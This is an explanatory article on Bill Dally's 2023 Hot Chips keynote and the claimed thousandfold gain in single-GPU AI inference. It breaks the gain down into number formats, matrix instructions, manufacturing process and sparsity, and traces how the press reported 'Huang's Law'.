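# Bill Dally's Hot Chips 2023 keynote on the thousandfold gain in GPU inference

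## GPU performance claims before the keynote, 2012 to 2022

At Hot Chips, a yearly conference of chip engineers, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally said on 29 August 2023 that a single Nvidia chip could run AI models about 1,000 times faster than one could ten years earlier. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once and are now the main hardware for AI. In his slides, *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Dally attributed the gain to number formats, complex instructions, manufacturing process and sparsity. People still cite the talk largely for this breakdown, because it attributes a factor of only about 2.5 to newer manufacturing processes, which make smaller transistors. A 2025 essay in the newsletter The Chip Letter used the breakdown to explain "Huang's Law", the claim that GPU performance on AI grows faster than Moore's Law would suggest.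 Bankers also use the name, as in MUFG's *Huang's Law Replaces Moore's Law Using Software on a Chip* (2026).

Dally chaired Stanford's computer science department before joining Nvidia in 2009, and has published designs for special-purpose accelerators since 1985. According to Merritt's December 2020 Nvidia blog post, *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Highlights New AI Research in GTC Keynote*, Dally assigned Nvidia researcher Bryan Catanzaro in 2011 to work with Stanford's Andrew Ng on what became cuDNN, Nvidia's software library for neural networks. Dally runs Nvidia's research group, so when he explains where the speed came from, he is partly describing his own team's work.

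### What the figure counts

Inference means running a trained AI model to get answers. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. In his 2023 slides, Dally estimated that training one large model costs $10 million to $50 million in GPU time, and that inference takes less than a second of GPU time per query.

Most of the work in either case is one small step, repeated. A neural network consists of layers, and each output of a typical layer is a weighted sum of its inputs:

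y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each term in a sum requires one multiplication and one addition to the running total, together called a multiply-accumulate. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiply-accumulates, then only about 1,000 further steps, one for each sum. A chip that does multiply-accumulates faster is therefore likely to run the whole network faster.

How fast it can do them depends on the number format, meaning how the chip stores a number and in how many bits. Dally (2021), in *Logarithmic Numbers and Asynchronous Accumulators*, gives the layouts. FP32, 32-bit floating point, has one bit for the sign, 8 for an exponent and 23 for the fraction. INT8, an 8-bit integer, has one bit for the sign and 7 for the size. Take a weight of 0.7:

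- In FP32 the chip stores it as 1.4 × 2⁻¹. The bits are 0 for the sign, 01111110 for the exponent and 01100110011001100110011 for the fraction, which come to about 0.69999999.
- INT8 has no fractions, so the software first picks a scale. If the largest weight in the layer is 1, it can let 127 stand for 1. Then 0.7 becomes 88.9, which rounds to 89, or 0 1011001 in bits. Read back, that is 89/127, or about 0.701.

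An error of a tenth of a percent does little harm, but rounding can cause much larger relative errors in small weights. On the same scale, 0.012 becomes 1.52, rounds to 2, and converts back to 0.0157, which is 31% too large. Dally's slides list the error as 33% for INT8 and 0.000006% for FP32.

Neural networks tolerate low-precision numbers surprisingly well. According to The Chip Letter's essay, a low-precision multiplier needs fewer transistors, so designers can fit more multipliers on a chip of a given size. Shorter numbers also use less memory and memory bandwidth, the amount of data per second that a chip can move to and from its main memory.

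Chipmakers state speed in trillions of operations per second, written TOPS for any format and TFLOPS for floating point. One multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. The advertised figure is normally the chip's theoretical peak, which is the number of arithmetic units times the operations each completes per clock tick times the ticks per second. Nvidia's V100 chip of 2017 had 5,120 general-purpose cores and a peak of 15.7 TFLOPS in FP32, according to a sales presentation by Nvidia's Benami (2018). Each core can finish one multiply-accumulate per tick, so the clock must run at about 1.53 billion ticks per second (5,120 × 2 × 1.53 billion ≈ 15.7 trillion). The peak rate assumes that every unit has new numbers to work on at every tick. Real programs fall short, often because memory cannot deliver the numbers in time.

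### Moore's Law and Dennard scaling

Claims about GPU speed nearly always come with a comparison to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The law doesn't describe chip speed. It goes back to an article that Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, published in the trade journal *Electronics* in April 1965, as Brooks recounts. Moore first said the count doubled every year and later revised the period to two years.

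Speed came from a companion rule, Dennard scaling, named after Robert Dennard of IBM, who co-wrote the 1974 paper that set it out. If engineers shrink a transistor's length and width to 0.7 of their original size, its area halves, so twice as many fit on a chip. Under Dennard's rule, the voltage (V) and the capacitance (C, the charge needed per volt) also fall to 0.7, and the clock frequency (f) can rise by 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The power a switching transistor draws is proportional to C × V² × f, which comes to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half. With twice as many transistors each drawing half the power, the chip does about 2.8 times the switching per second for the same total power and heat.

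This stopped in the mid-2000s, around 2006 according to The Chip Letter's essay. Voltage could not keep falling, because transistors leak current when it gets too low. With the voltage fixed, each smaller, faster transistor draws as much power as the old one did, so a chip with twice as many gives off twice the heat. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's post on the 2023 keynote, Merritt names heat as one of the limits engineers hit. Transistor counts went on rising, but designers could no longer switch all those transistors at ever higher speeds without overheating the chip.

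Chip designers could still get more arithmetic out of each transistor and each unit of energy by building chips for a narrow kind of work. In *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, Hot Chips slides about Google's own AI chip, Google's engineers concluded that specialised designs were the only path left because transistors were "not getting much better". Dally (2015), in *High-Performance Hardware for Machine Learning*, similarly told a machine-learning conference that Moore's Law was no longer providing more compute.

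### Huang's "new law" of 2018

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told an audience in Beijing in 2017 that GPUs were advancing much faster than ordinary processors, as reported in PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO says Moore's Law is dead and GPUs will replace CPUs*. The version of this claim that people remembered came from his keynote at Nvidia's developer conference in San Jose on 27 March 2018 (Huang, 2018, *GTC 2018 Keynote*). "There's a new law going on, a supercharged law," he said (quoted in Heney, 2018, *Power of AI is on display at GPU Technology Conference*).

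His evidence was a 25-fold speed-up over five years in molecular dynamics, the simulation of how atoms move, with no AI involved. He said Moore's Law would have given a tenfold gain. That figure is generous to Moore's Law because it assumes doubling every 18 months, a popular version of the law that treats it as a prediction about speed. Doubling every two years gives a factor of 5.7.

The chart that Nvidia circulated with the slogan, which appears in Benami's presentation, covers eight scientific programs. Some simulate molecules (Amber, LAMMPS, NAMD), while others deal with particle physics or earthquakes. Nvidia ran them on whole servers, an older one with its M2090 GPU for 2013 and one with the V100 for 2018. The second server also had newer software, including version 9.0 of Nvidia's CUDA programming platform instead of 5.0. In one respect the chart is better evidence than a peak rate,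 because it measures performance on real programs. But the results reflect the servers and software as well as the chip, so they don't provide a single-GPU figure.

Huang's AI example was training AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, which had taken six days on two of Nvidia's GTX 580 cards and took 18 minutes on the company's new DGX-2 server. Fudzilla's *Move over Moore's Law* (2018) reported this as a factor of 500, though the exact ratio is 480. The DGX-2, which cost $399,000, contains 16 GPUs, so the gain per GPU is about 60. Huang openly attributed the speedup to more than the GPU. "It's about the entire stack," he said, meaning chips, connections, software and algorithms together. Dally's later charts covered a single chip instead of the whole stack.

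### Who named Huang's Law

Tekla Perry of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum named the law after Huang in an article headlined "Move Over, Moore's Law: Make Way for Huang's Law". She posted her own summary, *Move Over Moore's Law, Make Way For Huang's Law* (Perry, 2018), to the technology forum Slashdot, where readers were discussing it by 2 April 2018. A day later, a writer at Fudzilla doubted that the name would catch on. Bharath Ramsundar used the name the same month in an essay, *The Advent of Huang's Law*, and credited IEEE Spectrum with it.

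Most readers first heard of the law two and a half years later, when Christopher Mims wrote "I call it Huang's Law" in his Wall Street Journal column of 19 September 2020. Climateer Investing's *Huang's Law Is the New Moore's Law* (2020) quotes the column at length. Nvidia had just agreed to buy the chip designer Arm for $40 billion, and Mims offered the law as part of the explanation. The law's subject had changed since 2018. Mims's version was about chips for AI, which he said "more than double in performance every two years". Dally told him that the performance of Nvidia's chips on an important class of AI calculations had increased 317-fold between November 2012 and May 2020.

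The column's definition and its figure do not match. Doubling every two years for seven and a half years gives a factor of 13, whereas a factor of 317 requires doubling about every 11 months. Readers could therefore take Huang's Law to be barely distinguishable from Moore's or much faster. Nvidia chose the faster version that December, when Dally told the company's Chinese conference that Huang's Law was "the metric that matters" and Merritt's post defined it as the prediction that GPUs will double AI performance every year.

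Sources disagree on who coined the name "Huang's Law". The Journal claimed it in a summary line, "which we named for the CEO of Nvidia", preserved by Lifeboat Foundation's *Huang's Law Is the New Moore's Law* (2020). Joel Hruska of ExtremeTech also credited the Journal's Mims, in an article reposted by news technologie 25 (2020), though he denied that any such law existed. Nvidia's own post on the 2023 keynote credits IEEE Spectrum with coining the name and the Journal with popularising it. The dates favour Nvidia's account, since Perry's headline in Spectrum appeared in spring 2018, but Mims may have come up with the name independently.

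### The 317-fold chart

The Next Platform reported that at a machine-learning conference in 2019, Dally claimed a 110-fold gain in the energy efficiency of inference over six years. Much of the gain came from using shorter numbers. The energy used for arithmetic grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so going from 32 bits to 8 reduces it by a factor of 16. In the 2023 keynote, Dally credited number formats with the same factor of 16, but as a gain in speed. NVIDIA had already promised "1,000X computing performance every 10 years" in a company presentation from about 2019, which amounts to doubling every year, since ten doublings make 1,024.

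The chart behind Mims's number was in Dally's slides by April 2021, under the title "Single-Chip Inference Performance - 317X in 8 years". Dally (2022), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, showed it again on 16 March 2022 to a local chapter of the Association for Computing Machinery in Orange County, California. It plots six GPUs:

| GPU | Year | Peak rate plotted (TOPS) | Format behind the rate | Gain over the previous GPU |
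|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.94 | FP32 | – |
| M40 | 2015 | 6.84 | FP32 | 1.7x |
| P100 | 2016 | 21.2 | FP16 (16-bit floating point) | 3.1x |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | FP16, on Tensor Cores | 5.9x |
| Q8000 | 2018 | 261 | INT8, on Tensor Cores | 2.1x |
| A100 | 2020 | 1,248 | INT8, on Tensor Cores, with sparsity | 4.8x |

Tensor Cores are Nvidia's circuits for multiplying small matrices in a single instruction. Sparsity here means skipping weights that are zero. The figure of 317 is the last rate divided by the first (1,248 / 3.94).

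The vertical axis is labeled "Int 8 TOPS", but only the last two points are INT8 rates. Each point is the fastest rate, in any format, that Dally counted as usable for inference on that chip. This is a fair way to compare chips if the model still gives good answers in the shorter format, but it doesn't measure how much faster the same arithmetic became. The A100's figure also includes a doubling for sparsity, which applies only if enough of a model's weights are zero. Dally's slides give the rate without sparsity as well, 624 TOPS, which is a 158-fold gain since 2012. They also show that memory bandwidth grew eightfold, from 250 gigabytes per second on the K20X to 2 terabytes per second on the A100.

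Beside the chart, Dally wrote "Gains from" and listed three causes. The first was number representation, which went from FP32 through FP16 to INT8. The second was complex instructions, single commands that each make the chip do several or many multiply-accumulates. The third was process, the manufacturing generation, which went from 28 nanometres to 16 and then 7. He did not quantify the contribution of any of them in 2021 or 2022. A "factor of 2-2.5x" appears under the heading "Process" near the end of the 2022 slides, but it is a forecast of further gains from finer processes and is unrelated to the 317.

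That list omitted sparsity, although the chart marked it at the A100. On the closing slide, Dally attributed the yearly doubling to better number representation, complex instructions, sparsity and "plumbing", and moved process to a separate list of ways to keep the doubling going. Seventeen months later, at Hot Chips, he added one more chip to the chart, the H100 at 4,000 TOPS, and wrote a number next to each cause.

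## The keynote's four factors and how they multiply to a thousand

Beside the 2023 chart, Dally credited a gain of about 16x to number formats, 12.5x to complex instructions, 2.5x to the manufacturing process and 2x to sparsity. These multiply to exactly 1,000. Dividing the chart's last value, 4,000, by its first, 3.94, gives about 1,015. Six days earlier, in *GPUs, Deep Learning, and Chip Design*, Dally (2023) had shown the same seven chips at an event held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. He listed causes there but didn't put numbers on them.

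The chart still mixed number formats under an INT8 label, and the A100 and H100 rates both include the doubling for sparsity. The process column follows a later talk in Singapore, Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*.

| GPU | Peak rate plotted (TOPS) | Gain over the previous GPU | What the rate counts | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 3.94 | – | FP32 | 28 nm |
| M40 | 6.84 | 1.7x | FP32 | 28 nm |
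| P100 | 21.2 | 3.1x | FP16 | 16 nm |
| V100 | 125 | 5.9x | FP16, matrix instructions | 16 nm |
| Q8000 | 261 | 2.1x | INT8, matrix instructions | 16 nm |
| A100 | 1,248 | 4.8x | INT8, matrix instructions, sparsity | 7 nm |
| H100 | 4,000 | 3.2x | FP8 or INT8, matrix instructions, sparsity | 5 nm |

The four factors cover only the chip. Dally added on the slide that AI models had also become more efficient, which would put the overall gain above 1,000x.

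### Number formats: 16x

Dally told the audience that number formats had brought "the biggest gain", according to an IEEE Spectrum report that StatNano (2023) reposted. The K20X ran AI models in 32-bit arithmetic, and the H100 can do much of the work in 8 bits. This change accounts for a factor of 16, because the energy used in arithmetic grows with the square of the number of bits. As in long multiplication, a multiplier circuit multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other, so two 32-bit integers require 32 × 32 = 1,024 one-bit products and two 8-bit integers require only 64.

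The rule is rough for floating point, where the circuit multiplies the fractions but only adds the exponents. Dally's table, which lists energy in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), is a better check. He took the energy figures from a 2014 paper by Mark Horowitz, and they apply to 45 nm chips.

| Operation | Energy (pJ) | Area (µm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit integer add | 0.1 | 137 |
| FP32 add | 0.9 | 4,184 |
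| 8-bit integer multiply | 0.2 | 282 |
| FP16 multiply | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| FP32 multiply | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| Read 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 | – |
| Read 32 bits from main memory | 640 | – |

An FP32 multiplication takes 18.5 times the energy of an 8-bit one, and 27 times the area. A multiply-accumulate also needs an addition, and Nvidia's chips add up 8-bit products in 32 bits so that the running total doesn't overflow. The two operations together take 4.6 pJ in FP32 (3.7 for the multiplication and 0.9 for the addition) and 0.3 pJ in INT8 (0.2 and 0.1), a ratio of about 15, so 16x is a fair figure for the arithmetic circuits.

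A whole chip gains less from narrower numbers than the square rule suggests, partly because the energy for moving a number grows only in proportion to its width in bits. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues, 2021) lists the A100's peak rates without sparsity as 312 TOPS in FP16 and 624 in INT8, so halving the width doubled the rate instead of quadrupling it.

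Shorter numbers also must not degrade the model's answers. The H100 has two 8-bit floating-point formats, one with more precision and one with more range. Nvidia's Transformer Engine switches between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic as a model runs.

### Complex instructions: 12.5x

Before a GPU can multiply anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers to work on. Dally put this overhead at about 30 pJ per instruction, again for 45 nm. The multiply-accumulate itself costs 1.5 pJ in FP16, so nearly all the energy goes on preparation. (Ordinary processors are far worse. Dally's example is an ARM chip that spends 250 pJ on an instruction whose actual addition takes 0.032 pJ.)

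Nvidia's remedy was to make each instruction do more arithmetic. HFMA, the simplest instruction in Dally's comparison, does one multiply-accumulate in FP16. HDP4A does four. HMMA multiplies two 4×4 matrices of FP16 numbers and adds the result to a third matrix, and IMMA does the same for 8×8 matrices of INT8 numbers. Dally's energy figures give the following costs per operation:

| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic (pJ) | Arithmetic plus overhead (pJ) | Energy per operation (pJ) | Overhead as share of total |
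|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFMA | 2 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 15.8 | 95% |
| HDP4A | 8 | 6 | 36 | 4.5 | 83% |
| HMMA | 128 | 110 | 140 | 1.1 | 21% |
| IMMA | 1,024 | 160 | 190 | 0.19 | 16% |

*Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*, by Dally, Keckler and Kirk, confirms the count for HMMA. Each of the 16 numbers in a 4×4 result is a sum of four products, which makes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. With this count, going from HFMA to HMMA cuts the energy per operation by a factor of 14.4, close to Dally's 12.5. For IMMA, the paper gives only the size of the matrices, but the 1,024 operations can be calculated from that.

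Dally gives the overhead as 2,000% for HFMA, 500% for HDP4A, 22% for HMMA and 16% for IMMA, but these percentages mix two definitions. The HFMA and HDP4A figures divide the overhead by the arithmetic (30 / 1.5 for HFMA), while the HMMA and IMMA figures roughly match the overhead divided by the total (30 / 140 and 30 / 190). Dividing by the arithmetic alone would give 27% for HMMA and 19% for IMMA. Mixing the definitions slightly exaggerates the improvement, but the overhead still falls from 2,000% for HFMA to 19% for IMMA when the first definition is used throughout.

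Companies that design chips solely for AI can leave out most of the instruction machinery, but on these figures that would save at most 16% of the energy of an IMMA. This is the basis for Dally's remark, quoted by Merritt, that GPUs can be "as efficient as dedicated accelerators" and still be programmable.

The energy figures also show that the gains from formats and instructions depend on each other. An FP32 multiply-accumulate with 30 pJ of overhead uses 34.6 pJ. Switching it to FP16 reduces that to 31.5 pJ, a saving of 9%. Shorter numbers save a large share of the energy only when the overhead is small, so the split between 16x for formats and 12.5x for instructions depends partly on how the combined gain is divided.

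Dally did not show how he arrived at 12.5. Dividing 1,000 by the other three factors gives exactly 12.5, so he may have calculated it that way. If so, the figure includes some gains that have little to do with instructions. For example, the plotted rate rose 3.2x between the A100 and the H100, although both chips used 8-bit numbers and sparsity. That is more than the 2.5x Dally credited to process for the whole decade. A chip can also get faster by having more arithmetic units or drawing more power (the H100 draws 700 watts), but the slide lists neither separately.

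### Process: 2.5x

Dally attributed a 2.5x gain to Nvidia's move from a 28 nm process to a 5 nm one over the decade, but the keynote slides don't define that figure. Based on his later talks, it is probably the gain in performance per watt. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, from November 2024, Dally (2024) extended the chart to a 4 nm chip and wrote "~2.5x, 3x" on the process line. In Singapore he explained that he had used performance per watt to attribute gains to process, and that this gave 3x from 28 nm to 4 nm.

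Dally said the numbers in the process names, which would imply a larger gain (28 / 4 is 7), are "a little bit made up". He prefers the metal pitch, the spacing of the wires on the chip, which shrank by slightly less than 3x. A finer process also fits more transistors into the same area, which performance per watt doesn't capture, and Nvidia needed those transistors to build its matrix circuits.

### Sparsity: 2x

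Many weights in a trained network are so close to zero that removing them, which engineers call pruning, hardly changes the output. Researchers had known for years that they could prune most of a network's weights, but it was hard to get a speed-up from doing so. If the zeros fall at random, the chip has to keep track of where the remaining weights are, and this can take more time than the skipped multiplications save. According to Mishra and colleagues, networks with 95% of their weights removed sometimes ran slower than the originals. Dally said in Singapore that after co-writing a 2015 paper on pruning, he spent four or five years looking for hardware that could exploit it and published several ideas that turned out to be bad.

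What worked was to force the zeros into a regular pattern. In 2:4 sparsity, at least two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero. Take eight weights in two groups:

- Trained: 0.8, −0.1, 0.05, −0.6 | 0.02, 0.7, −0.3, 0.1
- Pruned: 0.8, 0, 0, −0.6 | 0, 0.7, −0.3, 0
- Stored: 0.8, −0.6 | 0.7, −0.3, with the positions 1, 4 | 2, 3

The chip uses the stored positions to pick out the matching inputs, then does four multiplications instead of eight. Each position takes two bits. With 8-bit weights, a group of four shrinks from 32 bits to 20.

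Pruning half the weights lowers accuracy at first. Mishra and colleagues restored it by repeating the entire training run with the zeros held in place, which roughly doubles the amount of training. They report that this preserved accuracy across a wide range of networks. In their tests on the A100, large matrix multiplications ran nearly twice as fast, and smaller ones sped up less.

### Hardware as the limit on AI

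In the keynote, Dally used the thousandfold gain to support a broader claim, that progress in AI has "been enabled by hardware and it's still gated by deep learning hardware" (quoted by Merritt in *Wide Horizons*). He and colleagues had made the historical argument in 2021. Deep learning needed algorithms, data and computing power. The core algorithms date from the 1980s or earlier, and large sets of labelled images were available in the 2000s, but the field took off only in 2012, when researchers trained AlexNet on two gaming GPUs.

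They also point to a 2010 Google experiment in which a neural network running on 16,000 ordinary processors learned to find cats on the internet. Researchers repeated it in 2012 with 48 GPUs. This is good evidence that GPUs made such work cheap enough for ordinary university groups, but weaker evidence that the work was impossible without them, since Google had already done it.

Dally and colleagues note that the computation behind the largest language models grew about 1,000-fold in two years, from BERT in 2018 to GPT-3 in 2020. On Dally's chart, a single GPU became 4.8 times faster in that time. Developers got most of the rest by using more GPUs, so the number of chips they could buy and connect limited them at least as much as the speed of each chip. Better algorithms also ease the hardware limit. Dally gave the example of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network that beat a rival called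 VGG with about a tenth of the operations.

### Logarithmic numbers, clipping and lower density

Much of the keynote was about where further gains might come from. In an experimental AI chip built by Nvidia's researchers, 47% of the energy went into arithmetic and most of the rest into moving data to and from small memories on the chip. Dally therefore expected further gains from number formats that take less energy to process.

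One candidate is logarithmic numbers, for which the chip stores only a sign and an exponent. The exponent can have a fractional part, like the 1.25 in 2^1.25. Multiplying only requires adding exponents, so 2^1.25 × 2^2.5 = 2^3.75. For 4-bit numbers, Dally gave a worst-case rounding error of 9%, compared with 13% for floating point and 33% for integers. However, adding two logarithmic numbers requires converting them to ordinary ones first. Dally proposed sorting the products into groups by the fractional part of the exponent, adding up each group using simple shifts, and converting only the group totals. Nvidia has applied for a patent on this method. In 2026 Dally acknowledged that the format had not caught on, because floating point is almost as good and engineers already know it.

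Optimal clipping concerns the range that a format covers. If a few weights reach 0.8 but most lie within 0.2 of zero, a 4-bit format stretched to 0.8 wastes most of its values on the outliers. Software can instead cut the range off at some limit s and treat everything beyond it as s. Sakr, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Clipping and Magnitude-aware Differentiation for Improved Quantization-aware Training*, express the expected squared error with B bits as

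J(s) = (4⁻ᴮ / 3) · s² · P(|x| ≤ s) + E[(|x| − s)² for |x| > s]

Here P is the share of values inside the range. The first term is rounding error and the second is clipping error. Halving s cuts the rounding term to about a quarter, as an extra bit would. Lowering s from 0.8 to 0.2 is therefore worth almost two bits, as long as few values lie beyond 0.2. Sakr and colleagues found a quick way to calculate the best s and used it to train several image-recognition networks in 4 bits, losing less than one percentage point of accuracy.

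Dally also wanted patterns sparser than two nonzero weights in four, and hardware that skips zeros among the activations, which are the values passed from one layer to the next.

### A scale factor for each small vector

Per-vector scaled quantization, or *VS-Quant* (Dai, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2021), addresses the same problem as clipping by using many small ranges instead of one. In the usual method, thousands of weights in a layer share one scale factor. Suppose the largest of them is 1.05. A signed 4-bit integer runs from −7 to 7 here, so each step is 1.05 / 7 = 0.15. A weight of 0.06 is 0.4 steps, so it rounds to 0.

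VS-Quant splits the weights into vectors of 16 to 64 neighbours and gives each vector its own scale factor. If the largest weight in one vector is 0.14, that vector's step is 0.14 / 7 = 0.02. The weight of 0.06 is then stored as 3, with no rounding error.

Storing a 32-bit scale factor for every 16 weights would use up much of the saving, so Dai and colleagues compress the scale factors as well. In the example, the largest step in the layer is 0.15. With 4 bits, a scale factor can be an integer up to 15, so the layer stores one shared floating-point number, 0.15 / 15 = 0.01, and the vector stores the integer 2. The chip recovers the weight as 3 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.06. The 4-bit scale factor adds 0.25 bits per weight, for a total of 4.25.

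The arithmetic stays cheap because the scale factors can wait until the end of each vector. If s_w is the scale factor of the weights and s_a that of the inputs, the chip computes

y = s_w · s_a · (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₆a₁₆)

Everything in the brackets is 4-bit integer arithmetic, and the chip applies the scale factors once per 16 multiply-accumulates.

Dai and colleagues tested the method on networks without retraining them. ResNet50, an image-recognition network, scored 76.2% at full precision. With 4-bit weights and inputs, it scored 75.3% using a floating-point scale factor for each vector and 70.8% using the best conventional scaling. At 3 bits, the scores were 69.8% and 8.0%, respectively. In a simulated chip design, a 4-bit version that stayed above 75% needed 37% less area and 24% less energy than an 8-bit one. These savings are well short of the fourfold reduction that the square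 rule predicts for the multipliers, because the rest of the chip shrinks less.

Nvidia has since used the idea in its NVFP4 format, introduced with the Blackwell GPUs. The format stores an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 four-bit numbers.

At the time of the keynote, Nvidia had tried VS-Quant on a 0.153-square-millimetre test chip made in a 5 nm process. Dally reported 95.6 TOPS per watt. The H100's 4,000 TOPS at 700 watts work out to 5.7 TOPS per watt, though that is for a complete product and 8-bit numbers. The test chip's designers, Keller and colleagues, measured the 95.6 on a single benchmarking layer at 0.46 volts, the chip's lowest voltage. On BERT-Base, at a normal 0.67 volts, the chip reached 38.7 TOPS per watt and lost 0.7% accuracy. Dally's closing slide nevertheless gives the 95.6 as a result "on BERT with negligible accuracy loss", and Merritt's post also describes it as a result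 on a language model.

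## Press coverage as "Huang's Law" and Nvidia's later versions, 2023 to 2026

On 7 September 2023, nine days after the keynote, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published *The Secret to Nvidia's Success*, which went through Dally's four factors one by one. The article, which StatNano reposted, is the most reliable of the press accounts, probably because the reporter worked from the talk itself. According to the article, Dally called the result Huang's Law, a name that doesn't appear in the text of his slides.

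The magazine's errors are small. It listed the process factor under the heading "Moore's Law", although Dally's 2.5x is probably a gain in performance per watt rather than transistor count. It also described structured sparsity as hardware that forces pruning, but software prunes the model beforehand.

Most other outlets relied on Merritt's post on Nvidia's blog. Nvidia published it on a Friday, according to *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* in Tom's Hardware, and TechPowerUp reprinted it almost word for word on Monday 2 October as *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Reaffirms Huang's Law* (2023). The post therefore probably dates from 29 September, a month after the talk. Merritt gave all four numbers correctly, but placed his description of the Transformer Engine in the Hopper chips (the H100's generation) between the 16x gain from number formats and the 12.5x gain from instructions.

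Tom's Hardware wrongly credited the 12.5x gain to Hopper's mix of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. Dally credited it to the DP4, HMMA and IMMA instructions, all of which Nvidia had introduced by 2018, four years before Hopper. The total gain from the A100 to the H100 was only 3.2x.

Zuhair's article for the hardware site Wccftech, *Huang’s Law Is The Catalyst That Drove NVDIA’s 1000x Chip Speedup*, got more wrong. Zuhair wrote that process shrinking "had no impact on this figure", but also quoted the 2.5x gain from it. Without that gain, the other three factors multiply to only 400. Zuhair also credited part of the speedup to NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs, although Dally's chart covers single GPUs. Finally, Zuhair described Moore's Law as a doubling every year, a rate that would have produced the same gain Zuhair thought it could not reach.

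HotHardware's *You've Heard Of Moore's Law For CPUs* presented a record of past gains as a forecast. It reported that Dally had "proposed" Huang's Law, which "predicts 1000X performance gains every ten years thanks to AI". The name was already five years old, and the chart covers a single past decade. HotHardware's explanation, that AI increasingly helps to design the chips, isn't among the four factors.

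The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 1000x Improvement in Single GPU Performance on AI Inference* listed the H100 at up to 68 teraflops, while Dally's slide listed it at 4,000 TOPS. The lower figure is probably the H100's rate in ordinary FP32. It is only 17 times the K20X's 3.94 teraflops, so readers could not have calculated the headline's 1000x from it.

Some of TechPowerUp's readers made better objections than the press did. One argued that 2.5x badly understates the contribution of TSMC, the chips' manufacturer. Between the 28 nm Titan X and Nvidia's 5 nm AD102 gaming chip, the reader wrote, clock speed rose nearly 2.5-fold and FP32 operations per clock cycle sixfold, a 15-fold gain that the reader attributed to the manufacturing process. That is compatible with Dally's number if his 2.5x is per watt, because the 15x measures total arithmetic, including any gain from drawing more power.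 The size of the process factor therefore depends heavily on how it is defined. The same reader combined several of the site's game benchmarks and found that graphics cards had become about ten times faster at games in the decade.

### Computex 2024: a thousandfold in eight years

At the Computex trade show in Taipei in June 2024, Huang said Nvidia had increased AI computing 1,000-fold in only eight years, IoT World Today reported. His figures were 19 TFLOPS for the Pascal GPUs of 2016 and 20,000 for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, a ratio of 1,053. Dally's chart lists the Pascal chip, the P100, at 21.2 TFLOPS, which would make the ratio 943. Huang's lower starting figure is probably for a slower version of the card.

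The P100's rate is for FP16 and Blackwell's is for FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. The Decoder noted that much of the gain came from this change. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) put it at a factor of four, one doubling for each halving of the width, and calculated that 263x would remain without it. (The Next Platform names the last chip as the B100, but 20,000 TFLOPS is Nvidia's figure for the faster B200.)

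Two more doublings are included. The 20,000 TFLOPS counts sparsity, and a Blackwell GPU consists of two dies, separate pieces of silicon that are each about as large as chipmaking equipment can print. Taking out all three leaves

1,053 / (4 × 2 × 2) ≈ 66

This gain, measured per die in FP16 without sparsity, is still well above the factor of 16 that doubling every two years would give. Much of it comes from matrix instructions, which the P100 lacked. The V100 added them a year later and was 5.9 times faster on the same 16 nm process.

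The Next Platform estimated that a P100 cost around $5,000 at launch and expected a Blackwell GPU to cost $35,000 to $40,000, about 7.5 times as much. By those estimates, the peak rate per dollar rose about 140-fold.

Huang also compared how much energy GPUs running a large language model use to generate one token, which is a word or piece of a word. For the P100 he gave 17,000 joules, which The Next Platform equated with running two light bulbs for two days. That comparison can't be right, since a single 60-watt bulb uses 17,000 joules in less than five minutes.

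### Huang's statement of January 2025

"Our systems are progressing way faster than Moore's Law," Huang told the news site TechCrunch in January 2025, around the CES trade show in Las Vegas. According to TechSpot, he also said that Nvidia's AI chips were 1,000 times better than those of a decade earlier. TechSpot, like Wccftech, described Moore's Law as a yearly doubling, which would also produce a gain of about 1,000 times in a decade.

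Huang's new evidence was the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs that he said was 30 to 40 times faster at inference than the H100. NVIDIA's *CES 2025 Highlights Deck* (2025) gives the rack's peak FP4 rate as 1.4 exaflops, or 1.4 million TFLOPS. That is roughly 20,000 TFLOPS per GPU, five times the H100's 4,000. If the 30-fold gain is also per GPU, a factor of about six must come from something other than peak arithmetic, such as memory, faster connections or software. Huang explained the gain by saying that Nvidia could "innovate across the entire stack", much as he had said in 2018. The same deck quotes the financial weekly Barron's on a "Hyper Moore's Law", another name for the idea.

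### Dally's update: 5,000x in twelve years

Dally gave a new total on 20 May 2026, in his lecture for the National University of Singapore's *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*. His chart still started with the K20X but now ended with Blackwell, which was 5,000 times faster. He gave a factor for each source of the gain except complex instructions. Dividing the total by the other factors leaves about 13 for those.

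| Cause | 2023 keynote, K20X to H100 | 2026 lecture, K20X to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16x | 32x |
| Complex instructions | 12.5x | about 13x (calculated) |
| Process | 2.5x | 3x |
| Sparsity | 2x | 2x |
| Second die | – | 2x |
| Total | 1,000x | 5,000x |

FP4 and the second die together account for a factor of four in the fivefold increase since the H100. Improvements in the manufacturing process add another 1.2x. The contribution of instructions has barely changed, although Dally said their overhead had fallen to about 11%.

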